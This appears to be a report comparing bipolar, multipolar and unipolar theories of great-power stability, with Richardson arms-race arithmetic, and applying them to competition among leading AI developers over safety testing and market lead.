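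The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that Waltz's premises contradict one another. Waltz claimed that a two-power world has no peripheries, which implies that a superpower must care about events everywhere. He also claimed that a superpower is so strong that even losing China hardly matters, which implies that it has little reason to care about most events. Waltz used the first claim to explain why the superpowers would resist aggression and the second to explain why they could stay calm.

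The Vietnam War illustrates the problem. The United States fought there for years over a country whose loss had little effect on the balance of power. Waltz's first premise helps to explain why it intervened, though the indifference he recommends in his last premise would have kept it out.

Christensen and Snyder think the tension is easy to resolve. They read Waltz as saying that a superpower should spend on a distant conflict only in proportion to the stakes for its own power, which are never high. They blame domestic politics and mistaken ideas for the times the superpowers did more, and describe bipolarity as "an ameliorator rather than a panacea".

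This makes the theory more consistent but weakens Waltz's claim that two powers will stop aggression early, which depends on their responding to distant events. If they respond only in proportion to their own interests, they will let many small aggressions pass, and an expanding state will have less reason to expect resistance. The theory then does more to explain why superpowers can safely hold back than why anyone should fear their response.

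### Nuclear weapons

The most common objection is that nuclear weapons kept the peace and the number of powers had little to do with it. Waltz's early answer was that the weapons had not created the two-power world. Even without them, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far more powerful than any other country, because they had much larger economies and populations, and each would still have been the other's main concern. This is a good explanation of why there were two powers, but it doesn't explain why they never fought.

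By 1988 Waltz had conceded that the change from several powers to two was unlikely to explain the peace by itself, though he still considered it a major reason. The two powers distrusted each other so deeply that one of their crises might well have led to war in an earlier age. He reasoned that a government can sensibly attack a conventionally armed opponent if it thinks it will probably win, but has to be certain of success against a nuclear power, since even a small chance of retaliation puts its cities at risk.

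The concession may weaken Waltz's argument more than he intended. He wrote that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero". If so, the number of powers makes very little difference to that probability once they all have such weapons. Christensen and Snyder suggest that a world of several nuclear powers could resemble the stable Europe of the 1880s, provided each had a force large enough to protect itself. Evidence from the Cold War can't settle whether they are right, so later researchers turned to earlier wars and tested the theories statistically.

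### Copeland and the declining power

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, challenged the argument on different grounds in the 1990s. He argued that great powers start major wars mainly when they are strong but expect to decline, because they would rather fight now than later from a weaker position. He asked whether such a power is more dangerous when it has one rival or several.

Suppose a state expects to fall behind over the next 20 years. If there are four other great powers, it has good reasons not to attack one of them. The others may unite against it, and even if they stay out and it wins, the war will leave it weaker than those that did not fight. Attacking would make sense only if it were much stronger than any other single power. If there is only one rival, these restraints disappear, and the declining state can attack when the two are equal, or even when it is slightly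 weaker. If it wins, nobody is left to challenge it.

Copeland supported the argument with wars from periods he classed as bipolar, including those between Sparta and Athens and between Carthage and Rome. These wars are useful cases because nuclear weapons do not complicate them. But such cases are few, and historians can dispute whether only two powers mattered in each.

A defender of Waltz could point to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union declined steeply in the 1980s, faced a single rival, and gave up its empire without attacking. This is evidence against any claim that a declining power in a two-power world will usually fight. But here too, nuclear weapons could also explain the outcome, since no Soviet leader could have expected to win a war with the United States. Copeland's logic is therefore most worrying where a declining rival could make some drastic move without being destroyed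 in return.

### Two leading AI companies

Waltz's argument requires a wide gap between the top two powers and everyone else, and there was no such gap among AI developers in the summer of 2026. But suppose two American companies pulled so far ahead that no one else could catch them.

Waltz's point about clarity would carry over well to two AI companies. Each would know whose products, prices and hiring to watch, rather than having to track a dozen competitors that might overtake it. But it might still not know how strong its rival is. The superpowers could photograph each other's missile sites from satellites, while a company can keep its best model private for months. When two rivals watch only each other and cannot see very much, they may well assume the worst. Waltz expected each power in a two-power world to read the other's defensive measures as offensive. An AI company might similarly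 think a rival is delaying a release to hide a breakthrough, when the rival is only testing.

Waltz's point about self-reliance applies poorly to AI developers. The superpowers could lose China as an ally because most of their strength was at home, but OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on other companies' chips. A developer that lost a major supplier could fall out of the top rank. That makes a leading AI company more like Germany in 1914, which could not do without Austria-Hungary, than like the United States at Suez. Contracts and courts make a sudden break less likely than it was between allied states, but developers still depend on their suppliers.

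It is also unclear whether the companies would learn caution from pressure. In a Cold War crisis, one side tried to change something and the other could block it, as when Western aircraft supplied Berlin during the Soviet blockade. A company usually has no such way to block a rival's advance in AI. It can hire away researchers or lobby the government, but its most obvious response is to move faster. Leaders on both sides of the Cold War could also see the danger they shared, and each crisis brought it back to mind. Companies that have never had a serious accident may learn from years of pressure only that the slower company loses customers.

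Waltz's ranking of overreaction and miscalculation is the part of his argument that changes most. His judgement that overreaction is the lesser evil depended on how much harm it did. Even in the Cold War, that harm was greater than his phrasing suggests, since the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, most of them neither American nor Soviet. The unnecessary weapons, at least, did no harm so long as nobody used them. Waltz argued that once both sides could retaliate after any attack, more weapons made neither side safer and posed no additional threat.

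AI development has no comparable point at which a company has enough. A more capable model attracts customers and may help to build the next one, so any lead benefits a company. Waltz argued that the value of conventional weapons depends on what a rival has, while a fixed number of nuclear weapons is enough. AI models resemble conventional weapons in this respect. Companies also build models to use them, whereas governments hope never to launch their nuclear missiles.

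A company might plan six months of safety tests, hear a rumour that its rival will release a similar model in three months, and cut its tests to two months so that it can release first. If the rumour is false, this mistake puts a poorly tested system into the hands of millions of people, whereas the equivalent mistake in the Cold War would have produced some unneeded missiles. If the system has a dangerous flaw, the company suffers only part of the harm, and the rest falls on people who had no say in the decision. The rival may then shorten its own tests, even though it had not planned an early release.

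A company that miscalculates by underestimating its rival may test for longer than competition would otherwise have allowed. It could lose money and its lead, but the public is no worse off and may be safer. For two companies, then, this kind of miscalculation may be less harmful than overreaction, which reverses Waltz's ranking. This may not hold for two governments competing over AI, because a government that misjudges its rival may still start a war.

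Other kinds of miscalculation remain dangerous. A company can misjudge its own technology, or assume that someone else will investigate a hazard that all developers share. The second mistake resembles the buck-passing of the 1930s, and Waltz's reasoning suggests that it is less likely with two companies than with ten. If only two can build the most advanced systems, neither can easily assume that someone else is doing the necessary research, though each might still leave the work to the other.

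A defender of Waltz could also argue that two dominant companies would behave responsibly because they would have the most to lose from a disaster. Waltz thought irresponsible behaviour was punished most heavily in a two-power world. But the superpowers were cautious because each expected the other to retaliate, whereas an AI company has no reason to punish a rival for skipping tests. A flawed AI system might also cause no visible harm for a long time. A government could provide the missing penalty through inspections or fines, which could make two companies in one country safer than Waltz's theory alone would suggest.

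Copeland's argument is harder to dismiss, because a company that expects to fall permanently behind could gamble on releasing a powerful system before it understands the risks, even though it cannot invade its rival. The threat of nuclear retaliation deterred the Soviet Union from gambling as it declined. The company would face no threat as severe, though its owners might prefer to sell it rather than take the risk.

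## Deutsch and Singer's argument that many powers are safer

Deutsch and Singer saw danger in the constant watching that Waltz thought would keep the peace between two rivals. Two hostile powers with nobody else to think about can turn any incident into a test of strength. A government with five rivals has less time for each of them and will probably need help from some of them on other matters. Deutsch and Singer built a simple model from these two ideas and used it to argue that more powers make war less likely.

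### Pairs of powers and cross-cutting ties

In a world of N independent powers, each can deal with N − 1 others. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. Two powers form one pair, three form three, and six form 15. Scholars call these possible dealings "interaction opportunities".

Extra pairs matter because they allow for mixed relationships. As Wayman summarises the argument, every conflict in a two-power world sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to regard the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, so a government has a reason to hold back against a rival whose support it may need later. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but both were hostile to Israel, which brought them closer than they would otherwise have been.

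Having more powers also means more countries can act as go-betweens. In 1968 the French government offered Paris as a place for the United States and North Vietnam to meet, and both could accept because neither had proposed it. Wayman adds that countries without extreme enemies can moderate the tone of politics generally.

Deutsch and Singer's argument requires the powers to be independent. If six powers form two tight blocs of three, nine of the 15 pairs are between enemies and six are between allies. If each bloc acts as a unit, only the relationship between the two blocs really matters. The argument therefore depends on cluster polarity as much as on the number of powers.

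Cross-cutting ties can also make conflicts worse. Wayman points out that a state threatened on one issue may stir up conflict over another to split its opponents. The Soviet Union won favour with some Arab countries, despite their dislike of its communism, by arming them against Israel. Their shared opposition to Israel brought them closer, but it also made war with Israel more likely.

More pairs also mean more possible quarrels, and a quarrel between two powers can draw in others. Gallop (2016) reports that militarised disputes involving more than two states have about a 15 per cent chance of becoming wars, compared with 2 per cent for disputes between two. Serious disputes probably attract more participants, so this doesn't prove that the extra states cause the wars. But it is a good reason not to treat a world of six powers as 15 separate relationships.

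### Dividing a limited supply of attention

The other part of the model is based on governments' limited attention. Leaders, diplomats and intelligence services have only so many hours. If a government in a system of N powers divides its foreign-policy attention equally among the others, each gets a share of 1/(N − 1).

| Number of powers | Pairs | Share of attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
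| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% |
| 11 | 55 | 10% |

Deutsch and Singer then suggested that a nation must give a rival "some minimum percentage" of its external attention before it will behave in ways that tend towards armed conflict. Adding powers reduces the share available for any one rival, and once that share falls below the minimum, a quarrel can't escalate.

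The value of the minimum matters a lot. If it is 25 per cent, a government that divides its attention equally can escalate a quarrel when there are five powers but not when there are six. If it is 10 per cent, the threshold offers no protection until there are 12 powers. There have rarely been that many great powers, so the argument needs a fairly high minimum to matter much in practice.

The model's conclusion also depends on there being a threshold. Suppose two powers that watch only each other would fight two wars a century on average. If the risk for each pair falls in proportion to attention, each of the 15 pairs in a six-power world would fight 0.4 wars a century, for a total of six. Each war involves two of the six powers, so the average power would still fight two wars a century, and dividing attention would not have made it safer.

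If a war requires both sides to be paying attention, the risk for each pair falls to a fifth of a fifth, or 0.08 wars a century, and the total for all 15 pairs falls to 1.2. This assumption may be more realistic for quarrels that escalate step by step as each government responds to the other, but it is less realistic for a surprise attack, where the victim's inattention helps the attacker.

Waltz's worry about miscalculation applies here too, since a government that divides its attention equally among five rivals may misread one of them or notice its preparations too late. Deutsch and Singer were thinking of governments that provoke each other into war. Less attention may well reduce that danger, but it would have been little help against Germany in the 1930s.

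Governments also don't have to divide their attention equally. A state with five rivals might give 80 per cent of its attention to a dangerous neighbour and 5 per cent to each of the other four. The average is still 20 per cent, but the relationship with the neighbour is nearly as intense as it would be in a two-power world. A crisis can concentrate attention this way within days.

### Richardson's arms race

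Deutsch and Singer used the mathematics of arms races to show why attention matters. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, described the security dilemma by saying that increasing armaments produces "a consciousness of the strength of other nations and a sense of fear" (quoted in Krzyżanowska-Skowronek, 2020). Richardson expressed the same idea in equations.

Let x and y be the military spending of two rival nations. In a simplified version where both react in the same way, the equations are:

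dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a nation's spending changes. The term with k is the nation's reaction to its rival's spending, and the term with a is its self-restraint as high spending becomes a burden. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would lead each nation to arm even if the other had no weapons.

Adding the equations shows what happens to the total:

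d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If k is smaller than a, restraint eventually halts the race and total spending settles at (g + h)/(a − k). For example, with k at 0.8, a at 1 and both grievances at 10, the total settles at 100. With k at 0.9, it settles at 200, so a small increase in fear can double the size of both armies. If k is larger than a, each increase in spending provokes a larger one, and the total grows without limit.

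Deutsch and Singer argued that a runaway arms race becomes less likely as the number of powers grows, because a government that must watch five rivals will react less strongly to any one of them, which reduces k. This is plausible for a race between two particular nations, but it leaves open what happens when all six powers arm at once.

The equations are also a rough guide to how real governments behave. Richardson described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) extended the model to allow for alliances and peacekeeping, and examined it using computer simulations and news data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Many of their simulations failed to converge. The equations are much more useful for checking whether an argument about arms races is logically consistent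 than for predicting what any government will spend.

### The race with more than two powers

The calculation below extends the simplified equations to N powers to check Deutsch and Singer's argument. It was done for this report and does not come from their article.

Suppose each power divides its attention equally and so reacts to each rival with strength k/(N − 1). It restrains its own spending with strength a, as before. The equation for power i is:

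dxᵢ/dt = [k/(N − 1)] × (total spending of its rivals) − axᵢ + g

Now suppose all the powers arm together, so that each spends the same amount, x. The rivals' total is (N − 1)x, and the two factors of N − 1 cancel:

dx/dt = (k − a)x + g

A runaway race still happens whenever k is greater than a, however many powers there are. A power with five rivals reacts only a fifth as strongly to each, but its five reactions add up to one full reaction.

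Division does weaken each rival's response to a single power's build-up. Suppose k is 0.3 and one power suddenly adds 100 units of arms. In a two-power world, its rival starts adding 30 units a year in response. In a six-power world, each of the five rivals starts adding only 6 units a year, though together they still add 30. No rival tries to match the first power, so the duel that worried Deutsch and Singer doesn't develop. This helps if the first power was only nervous, but if it was planning a conquest, its victims will be poorly prepared.

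The assumption that a government divides its reaction among its rivals may be too optimistic. A government that expects its rivals to combine against it has to count all their forces. If it reacts to each rival with full strength k, the condition for a runaway race becomes (N − 1)k > a, and extra powers make such a race more likely. The table uses k = 0.3 and a = 1, so a race runs away once the combined reaction, (N − 1)k, is greater than 1.

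| Number of powers | Combined reaction if attention is divided | Combined reaction if every rival counts in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With four powers, spending still levels off under either assumption. If every rival counts in full, adding a fifth power is enough to start a runaway race, even though no government fears any particular rival more than before.

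Real governments probably fall between these assumptions. A state can use the same army against any of five rivals if it faces them one at a time, but it will want a larger army if two or three might attack together. Alliances reduce the danger by turning some possible enemies into friends, though they also bring back the blocs that Deutsch and Singer wanted to avoid.

Deutsch and Singer's threshold could rescue their conclusion. If governments ignore any rival that gets less than the minimum share of attention, k effectively falls to zero and no race can start. But a defence ministry can notice that everyone is arming without studying any one foreign army closely, and it may respond to that general trend.

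*Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race* (Dresselhaus, 2022) also suggests that the number of powers doesn't by itself determine whether an arms race is stable. Dresselhaus found that every stable two-power solution of Richardson's mathematical model can be extended to a stable one with more powers, and that some stable solutions with many powers become unstable when reduced to two. This partly supports Deutsch and Singer, since additional powers can sometimes stabilize an arms race.

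In Richardson's equations, however, newcomers cannot calm an unstable arms race between two powers if those two keep reacting to each other as before and everyone answers arms with more arms. The newcomers' weapons only give the original two more to fear. A newcomer can help only if some state responds to a build-up by spending less, as it might when a friendly neighbour becomes strong enough to protect it.

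Richardson's own estimates give further reason to doubt that states divide their attention equally. In 1938 he judged how strongly ten nations had reacted to one another in 1935, relying mainly on British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*. He gave some pairs a reaction of zero because they more or less disregarded each other. Between Germany and Czechoslovakia, the figure was 2 in one direction and 36 in the other. When solved by computer, his ten-nation equations produce explosive growth in spending, despite the large number of powers. He probably underestimated how much the cost of weapons would restrain governments, so the size of that growth means little, but his figures still show how uneven reactions can be.

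### Why systems of many powers shrink

Deutsch and Singer conceded that balance-of-power systems destroy themselves in the long run, even when they have many members. If states occasionally disappear and new ones rarely replace them, the number of states must fall. Each loss also leaves the survivors with fewer rivals to watch, so under their model the system becomes more dangerous as it shrinks.

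Deutsch and Singer's historical example was Italy. They cited the historian Arnold Toynbee, who found that the number of Italian city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. That is a loss of about one state every three or four years.

The example fits the attention model poorly. A city-state that divided its attention equally among 70 rivals would give each less than 1.5 per cent, which is below any plausible minimum for escalation. Yet most of these states disappeared. Some may have been bought or inherited rather than conquered, but a more general explanation is that cities gave most of their attention to their neighbours. Florence had much more reason to worry about Pisa than about a small town on the other side of the peninsula. A system with dozens of members can therefore contain many local rivalries as intense as any between two superpowers.

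Leading AI developers are easier to replace than city-states, as Anthropic's rise showed. The long-run decline in the number of powers that Deutsch and Singer described would therefore apply to AI only if entry became too expensive or too slow to make up for mergers and failures. The rising cost of computing power could bring this about, although cheap methods or openly available models could make entry easier.

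### Rosecrance's objections and his mixed system

Richard Rosecrance, another American political scientist, argued that both sides had identified advantages but ignored costs. His article, *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future* (1966), appeared two years after the original exchange. *International Subsystems* lists his main claims.

Rosecrance agreed with Deutsch and Singer that a world of several powers has more opportunities for interaction, less obsession with any single rival, and fewer arms races. But he expected it to have more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. He also expected it to be harder to tell how a change in one place would affect the overall distribution of power. His position is consistent with the arithmetic of pairs, since 15 mild rivalries can produce more conflicts than one intense rivalry.

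He was just as critical of a world with two powers. Like Waltz, he thought it had no peripheries and many crises, but he didn't think the crises taught caution. He expected each power to take risks close to the brink of war, be drawn into spirals of hostility, and have a strong motive to expand. He also thought détente, a lasting relaxation of tension, was impossible between them.

This last claim soon looked too strong. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were signing arms-control agreements, although they were still the only superpowers. Rosecrance could have replied that the two blocs had loosened by then, and Wayman's classification of Europe in the early 1970s supports this.

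Rosecrance preferred a "bi-multipolar" system that would combine the best features of bipolar and multipolar systems. Two powers would remain much stronger than the rest, but there would be enough independent states to prevent the world from splitting into two camps. In principle, the two strongest could stop local wars from spreading, and the others could mediate when the two quarrelled. The combination avoids the worst features of each system only if the two leaders tolerate independent states. If they compete to recruit them, the world could split into two blocs again.

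Analysts disagree about whether such a system exists today. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes the emerging distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity", meaning a world with two pre-eminent powers and several other important ones. Supporters of this label point out that the American-led and communist camps together produced 88 per cent of the world's economic output in 1950, while the corresponding groups of countries now produce 57 per cent. The political scientist Drezner considers the data for this view in *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not* but still sees a bipolar world.

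In AI, Rosecrance's middle powers would be weak, because the United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power. But a country could host talks or propose inspection rules without having a leading developer of its own. Both governments would have to trust it, and it might also need to have something they want, such as equipment for making chips.

### Several AI companies

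The leading American AI companies have many of the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer hoped for, including shared investors, suppliers and customers. An investor with similar stakes in several developers has a reason to prefer caution, because it gains little when one developer takes business from another and could lose on all its stakes if an accident discredits the industry.

Other ties intensify competition instead. A chip supplier earns more when its customers compete harder, whereas the French government had nothing to sell to both sides when it offered Paris for the talks on Vietnam. Business customers can require every developer to meet the same safety standard, but they can also switch quickly to whichever model is best, so a developer that falls behind loses more business.

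A larger problem is that cross-cutting ties reduce hostility, but AI companies can race without it. Governments usually need a serious quarrel before they fight, whereas two companies on good terms, with a shared investor, can both shorten their safety tests because each wants to release its product first. Their ties may discourage sabotage and lawsuits but do little to slow development.

Limited attention is also less of an obstacle for companies than it was for Cold War governments. A foreign ministry needed specialists to judge each rival's intentions, while an AI company can learn a lot about its rivals from published test scores. The company also doesn't need a separate response to each competitor, because training a better model improves its position against all of them, just as one army can be used against several neighbours.

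A company will tend to give whatever attention it has to the leader, because the leader sets the standard that everyone else has to beat. Similarly, Motin (2024) finds in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that when there are three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Competing companies have less scope for such an alliance, so each is more likely to chase the leader by itself.

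The earlier equations can represent this kind of contest. Suppose there are five companies, and x now stands for the effort each puts into developing AI quickly. The four that are behind react only to the leader, with full strength k, and the leader reacts only to the company in second place. The top two are then in an ordinary two-sided race, which escalates without limit if k is greater than a. The other three raise their effort as the leader does. Adding more companies behind them does not change the condition for escalation.

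Additional companies can still increase the pressure by making it more likely that somebody will pull ahead. Suppose each company has an independent 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a given quarter. The chance that at least one rival makes a breakthrough is then 20 per cent for a company with one rival and 67 per cent for a company with five. The company with five rivals would have to respond to a new advance in about two quarters out of three, even if it could ignore most of its rivals most of the time.

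Deutsch and Singer's argument would work better if AI companies specialised. A breakthrough in video generation might barely affect a company that makes models for drug discovery, and more companies could then mean several separate contests with less at stake in each. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models to many of the same customers, so an advance by any one of them is a problem for the other two.

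## The argument that one dominant power is safest

Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer about how many great powers made competition least dangerous, but all three assumed that great powers would always compete. Other scholars have argued that the safest world has one power so strong that no other can compete with it for first place. This view reverses classical balance-of-power theory, which treats a dominant power as the main threat to everyone else.

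### Organski and Gilpin on rising challengers

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that great powers are most likely to fight when a fast-growing challenger has nearly caught up with the leader, because each can then hope to win. When one is much stronger, the weaker does not dare to attack, and the stronger can usually get its way without fighting.

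Suppose, as a rough illustration, that leading the system is worth 100 units to the challenger, that a war would do it 40 units of harm, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined strength. With a 20 per cent share, its expected gain from war is only 20, so it stays at peace. Once its share passes 40 per cent, the expected gain exceeds the harm and war starts to look worthwhile.

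Organski's followers add that the challenger must also be dissatisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, while Germany's rise led to two wars. In the example, a more contented challenger that valued leadership at only 60 would need a two-thirds chance of winning before it attacked.

Robert Gilpin made a similar argument about longer periods in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought an international system was stable when the ranking of states was clear and nobody challenged the leader. In his account, economic and technological change gradually erodes that ranking, until a war over who will lead starts from a crisis that might once have passed peacefully.

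Gilpin's work is also a foundation of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state keeps order by setting the rules. According to NDU Press (2020), these rules favour the dominant state's ideology and policies, and make the system cheaper to police. Weaker states may get peace, but under rules they would not have chosen.

### Wohlforth's case for American dominance

William Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that America's time as the only great power would be long and peaceful. Most scholars in the 1990s expected it to be short.

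The argument's first premise was the size of the American lead. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) pointed out in *American Primacy in Perspective* that since the Soviet collapse Russia had declined further and Japan had stagnated. The lead was still enormous around 2010. According to figures collected by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro in *Unrest Assured*, the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and its military research budget alone equalled 80 per cent of China's entire defence spending.

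Wohlforth argued that a lead of this size removes two old causes of war. The first is rivalry over who leads, since no state can sensibly adopt a policy that depends on defeating the United States. The second is competition among the other major powers. The United States can protect several of them at once and settle their local disputes, and they have less reason to arm against each other because everyone knows that the side the United States supports will win. Removing this second cause depends on American involvement, and Wohlforth thought the main threat to the arrangement was that the United States would withdraw.

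He expected the lead to last partly because of geography. Earlier coalitions had formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose armies could march into their neighbours' territory, but oceans separate the United States from every other major power. A state that tried to match American strength would alarm its own neighbours first. If China armed, for example, Japan and India would have more reason to seek American help than to join China against the United States.

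Allies also find it hard to combine their forces. Let s be the leader's share of all the powers' strength, and e the fraction of their combined strength that the others can actually use together. The coalition is weaker than the leader if:

e(1 − s) < s

If the allies lose nothing by combining (e = 1), the leader needs more than half of all strength to be safe from them. If mistrust and poor coordination reduce e to 0.6, it needs only 37.5 per cent. Wohlforth's two reasons for durability, the leader's size and the challengers' fear of one another, correspond to a high s and a low e.

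### Why Waltz and Layne expected it to end

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, called unipolarity the least durable arrangement. He thought a dominant power would exhaust itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if it behaved well, he thought, weaker states would worry about its future conduct and would build up their strength or form alliances against it. He saw no reason for other countries to trust unchecked American power when America's founders had not trusted unchecked power in their own government.

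The loss of a serious opponent could also make the leader erratic. Waltz thought a constant threat had kept American policy consistent during the Cold War. In the 1990s, with that threat gone, the United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election.

Christopher Layne, another American political scientist, had also predicted that several great powers would soon emerge. By 2000 none had. Waltz explained that earlier great wars had left several strong states that could form a new balance, while the Cold War had not. He insisted that balance would return but said that his theory gave no way to predict when. That makes the prediction hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to another decade of American dominance by saying that balance will come later.

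Waltz was largely right about China, which he expected to become a great power almost without trying. He also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons as memories of the Second World War faded, but a quarter of a century later it had not. His own description of Asia gives some support to Wohlforth, because in it the country that most worried Japan was China.

### Monteiro's wars with weaker states

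Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but pointed out that most other kinds of war remain possible. He divided the other states into major powers, which can deter an attack by anyone, and minor powers, which cannot. In his examples, every major power has nuclear weapons.

A minor power threatened by one great power can look to another for protection, but only if another exists. The Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "We don't have a patron anymore" after the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

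Monteiro then considered three strategies open to the dominant power. In the first, defensive dominance, it tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. A hostile minor power cannot be sure that this restraint will last, so it arms, and may try to build nuclear weapons. The dominant power has good reason to stop it, because a nuclear-armed state is almost impossible to coerce. The weaker state would certainly lose its deterrent by giving in, whereas refusing may lead to war but leaves at least some chance of keeping the deterrent.

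War can also start because a minor power misjudges how much the leader will tolerate. Monteiro's examples are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and Serbia's violence in Kosovo in 1999.

In the second strategy, offensive dominance, the leader uses its strength to change things in its favour, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Other hostile states then have more reason to arm. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American officials that their country had nuclear weapons.

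The third strategy is disengagement, in which the leader leaves other regions alone. The leader fights fewer wars, but other states may fight more. Monteiro had no direct evidence for this, because the United States had not disengaged since the Cold War. He noted that India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999 while the United States was busy in Kosovo, but Pakistan had begun planning its Kargil operation years earlier.

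Monteiro also compared the records of the three systems. He counted one "great-power year" for each year a great power held that rank, so a decade with five great powers gives 50. The last row of the table divides his totals by calendar years instead of great-power years.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
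| Share of those years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Average time between such wars | 4 years | 15 years | 5.5 years |

The years of American dominance look much the worst by Monteiro's measures, but his method averages the wars of the multipolar period across about six great powers at a time. A government asking how often it will go to war may want that average. For how often any great power starts or joins a war, the relevant figures are in the last row, where the multipolar period is worst. The two-power period does best on every measure, though its total of three wars leaves out most of the superpowers' proxy wars.

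The 59 per cent figure also depends heavily on two long wars. By Monteiro's dates, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years, and in 11 of those it was fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq or both. Without these two wars, it would be 9 per cent. Monteiro could fairly object to leaving them out, since the invasion of Iraq is his main example of what a dominant power does when nobody can stop it.

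Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measures a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He preferred to count all wars, the number of people killed, or a person's chance of dying in organised violence, and said that by these measures the world had never been so peaceful. He also pointed out that well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents. A theory about how states respond to one another does not obviously explain those long campaigns.

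His measures are better for judging how peaceful the world is, but they don't show that American dominance caused the peace. Nuclear weapons still deterred the major powers, and most governments may have been content with their position, as power-transition theorists would suggest. Wohlforth conceded that his original argument was incomplete, because it depended on the United States choosing to provide security and included little about minor powers. He also doubted that having a great-power protector makes small states safer overall, since allies can spread or prolong a war.

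### After the return of great-power rivalry

Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that no major power was likely to do anything that would invite the focused hostility of the United States. Russia did so in 2022 with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by then American leaders of both parties described China as a strategic rival. Either the world was no longer unipolar, in which case the United States' lead had lasted about three decades at most, or it was still unipolar and that lead did not deter Russia.

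Wohlforth has a partial answer. He had warned that his argument was weaker for conflicts between a major power and a lesser state without close ties to the United States, and Ukraine had no American promise of defence. But this exception covers a large part of the world, and a war within it can still bring nuclear powers close to fighting each other.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that the United States is less dominant than it was but still safely ahead of China. A reply from the Cato Institute agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". The disagreement is partly about how large a lead must be to count as dominance.

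A lead in technology may also matter less than it seems. One contribution to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange about the article, argues that a country needs only a sufficient amount of "good enough" equipment to influence major decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the world's chips. If China and the United States went to war, better American technology might not decide the outcome.

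### A leading AI company as the dominant power

Wohlforth's argument holds only if the lead is too large to contest, everyone can see it, and its holder has limited aims. Among AI developers, the first condition fails on almost any measure. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the five large American developers' compute in late 2025, so by the coalition formula the other four together could outmatch it even if they lost 60 per cent of their strength by combining. They also don't need to combine, since a single competitor can overtake the leader and leads have often lasted only weeks.

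The leader's methods also leak, so its spending helps its followers. If it spends a year finding out which way of training works, a competitor can learn the answer from a former employee or a published paper, and sometimes a product's success is enough to show that an approach is worth trying. Chips are harder to copy, so the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, comes closer to meeting the condition than any company does. Even so, a rival with "good enough" models might be able to do most of what it wants.

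The lead must also be visible, because rivals give up only if they know they can't win. Wohlforth later argued that a clear ranking also reduces disputes over status. AI developers' test scores are often too close to rank them, so each can believe it is about to take the lead. One developer could privately have a much better system, but its rivals would keep racing if they didn't know about it. Revealing the system might discourage some competitors, but it would also show thieves and foreign governments which developer to target.

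Limited aims are even harder to guarantee. Brooks and Wohlforth had advised the United States to follow a policy of "restraint and magnanimity". In *World Out of Balance*, they criticised the Bush administration for chafing at the constraints on American power. Dominance had not made the United States restrained. A company's aims can change faster than a country's, since a new owner or a government order may be enough to change them. Investors who have paid for a dominant position will also expect a return on it. Even a company with modest aims would have trouble proving to outsiders that its aims will stay modest.

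If all three conditions were met, a company with a secure two-year lead could spend six months testing a model without losing first place, though a careless one might skip the testing.

Monteiro's warning only partly applies to companies. A small developer threatened by a dominant one can go to court or ask regulators for help, so it is not in the position of Iraq in 1991. A government is in that position if it distrusts a foreign state that dominates AI and it has no other leading AI power to turn to. That government may try to steal the technology or build more nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may decide to stop it.

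These theories are also of limited use for understanding a decisive strategic advantage. Monteiro distinguishes a unipolar power, which other states can still resist on matters they care about, from a hegemon, which controls how all of them behave abroad. He says his theory would no longer apply if one country could destroy every rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. An AI system that gave its owner that ability would create something closer to an empire than to the America of the 1990s, and neither Wohlforth's evidence for peace nor Monteiro's evidence for war would cover that situation.

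### The passage to dominance

The American case provides very little evidence about gaining a dominant lead, as opposed to having one. The United States became the only great power because the Soviet Union collapsed, so it never had to pull away from a rival that was still strong. An AI developer probably would have to, and while its rivals could still hope to catch up, it would have none of the security that Wohlforth described.

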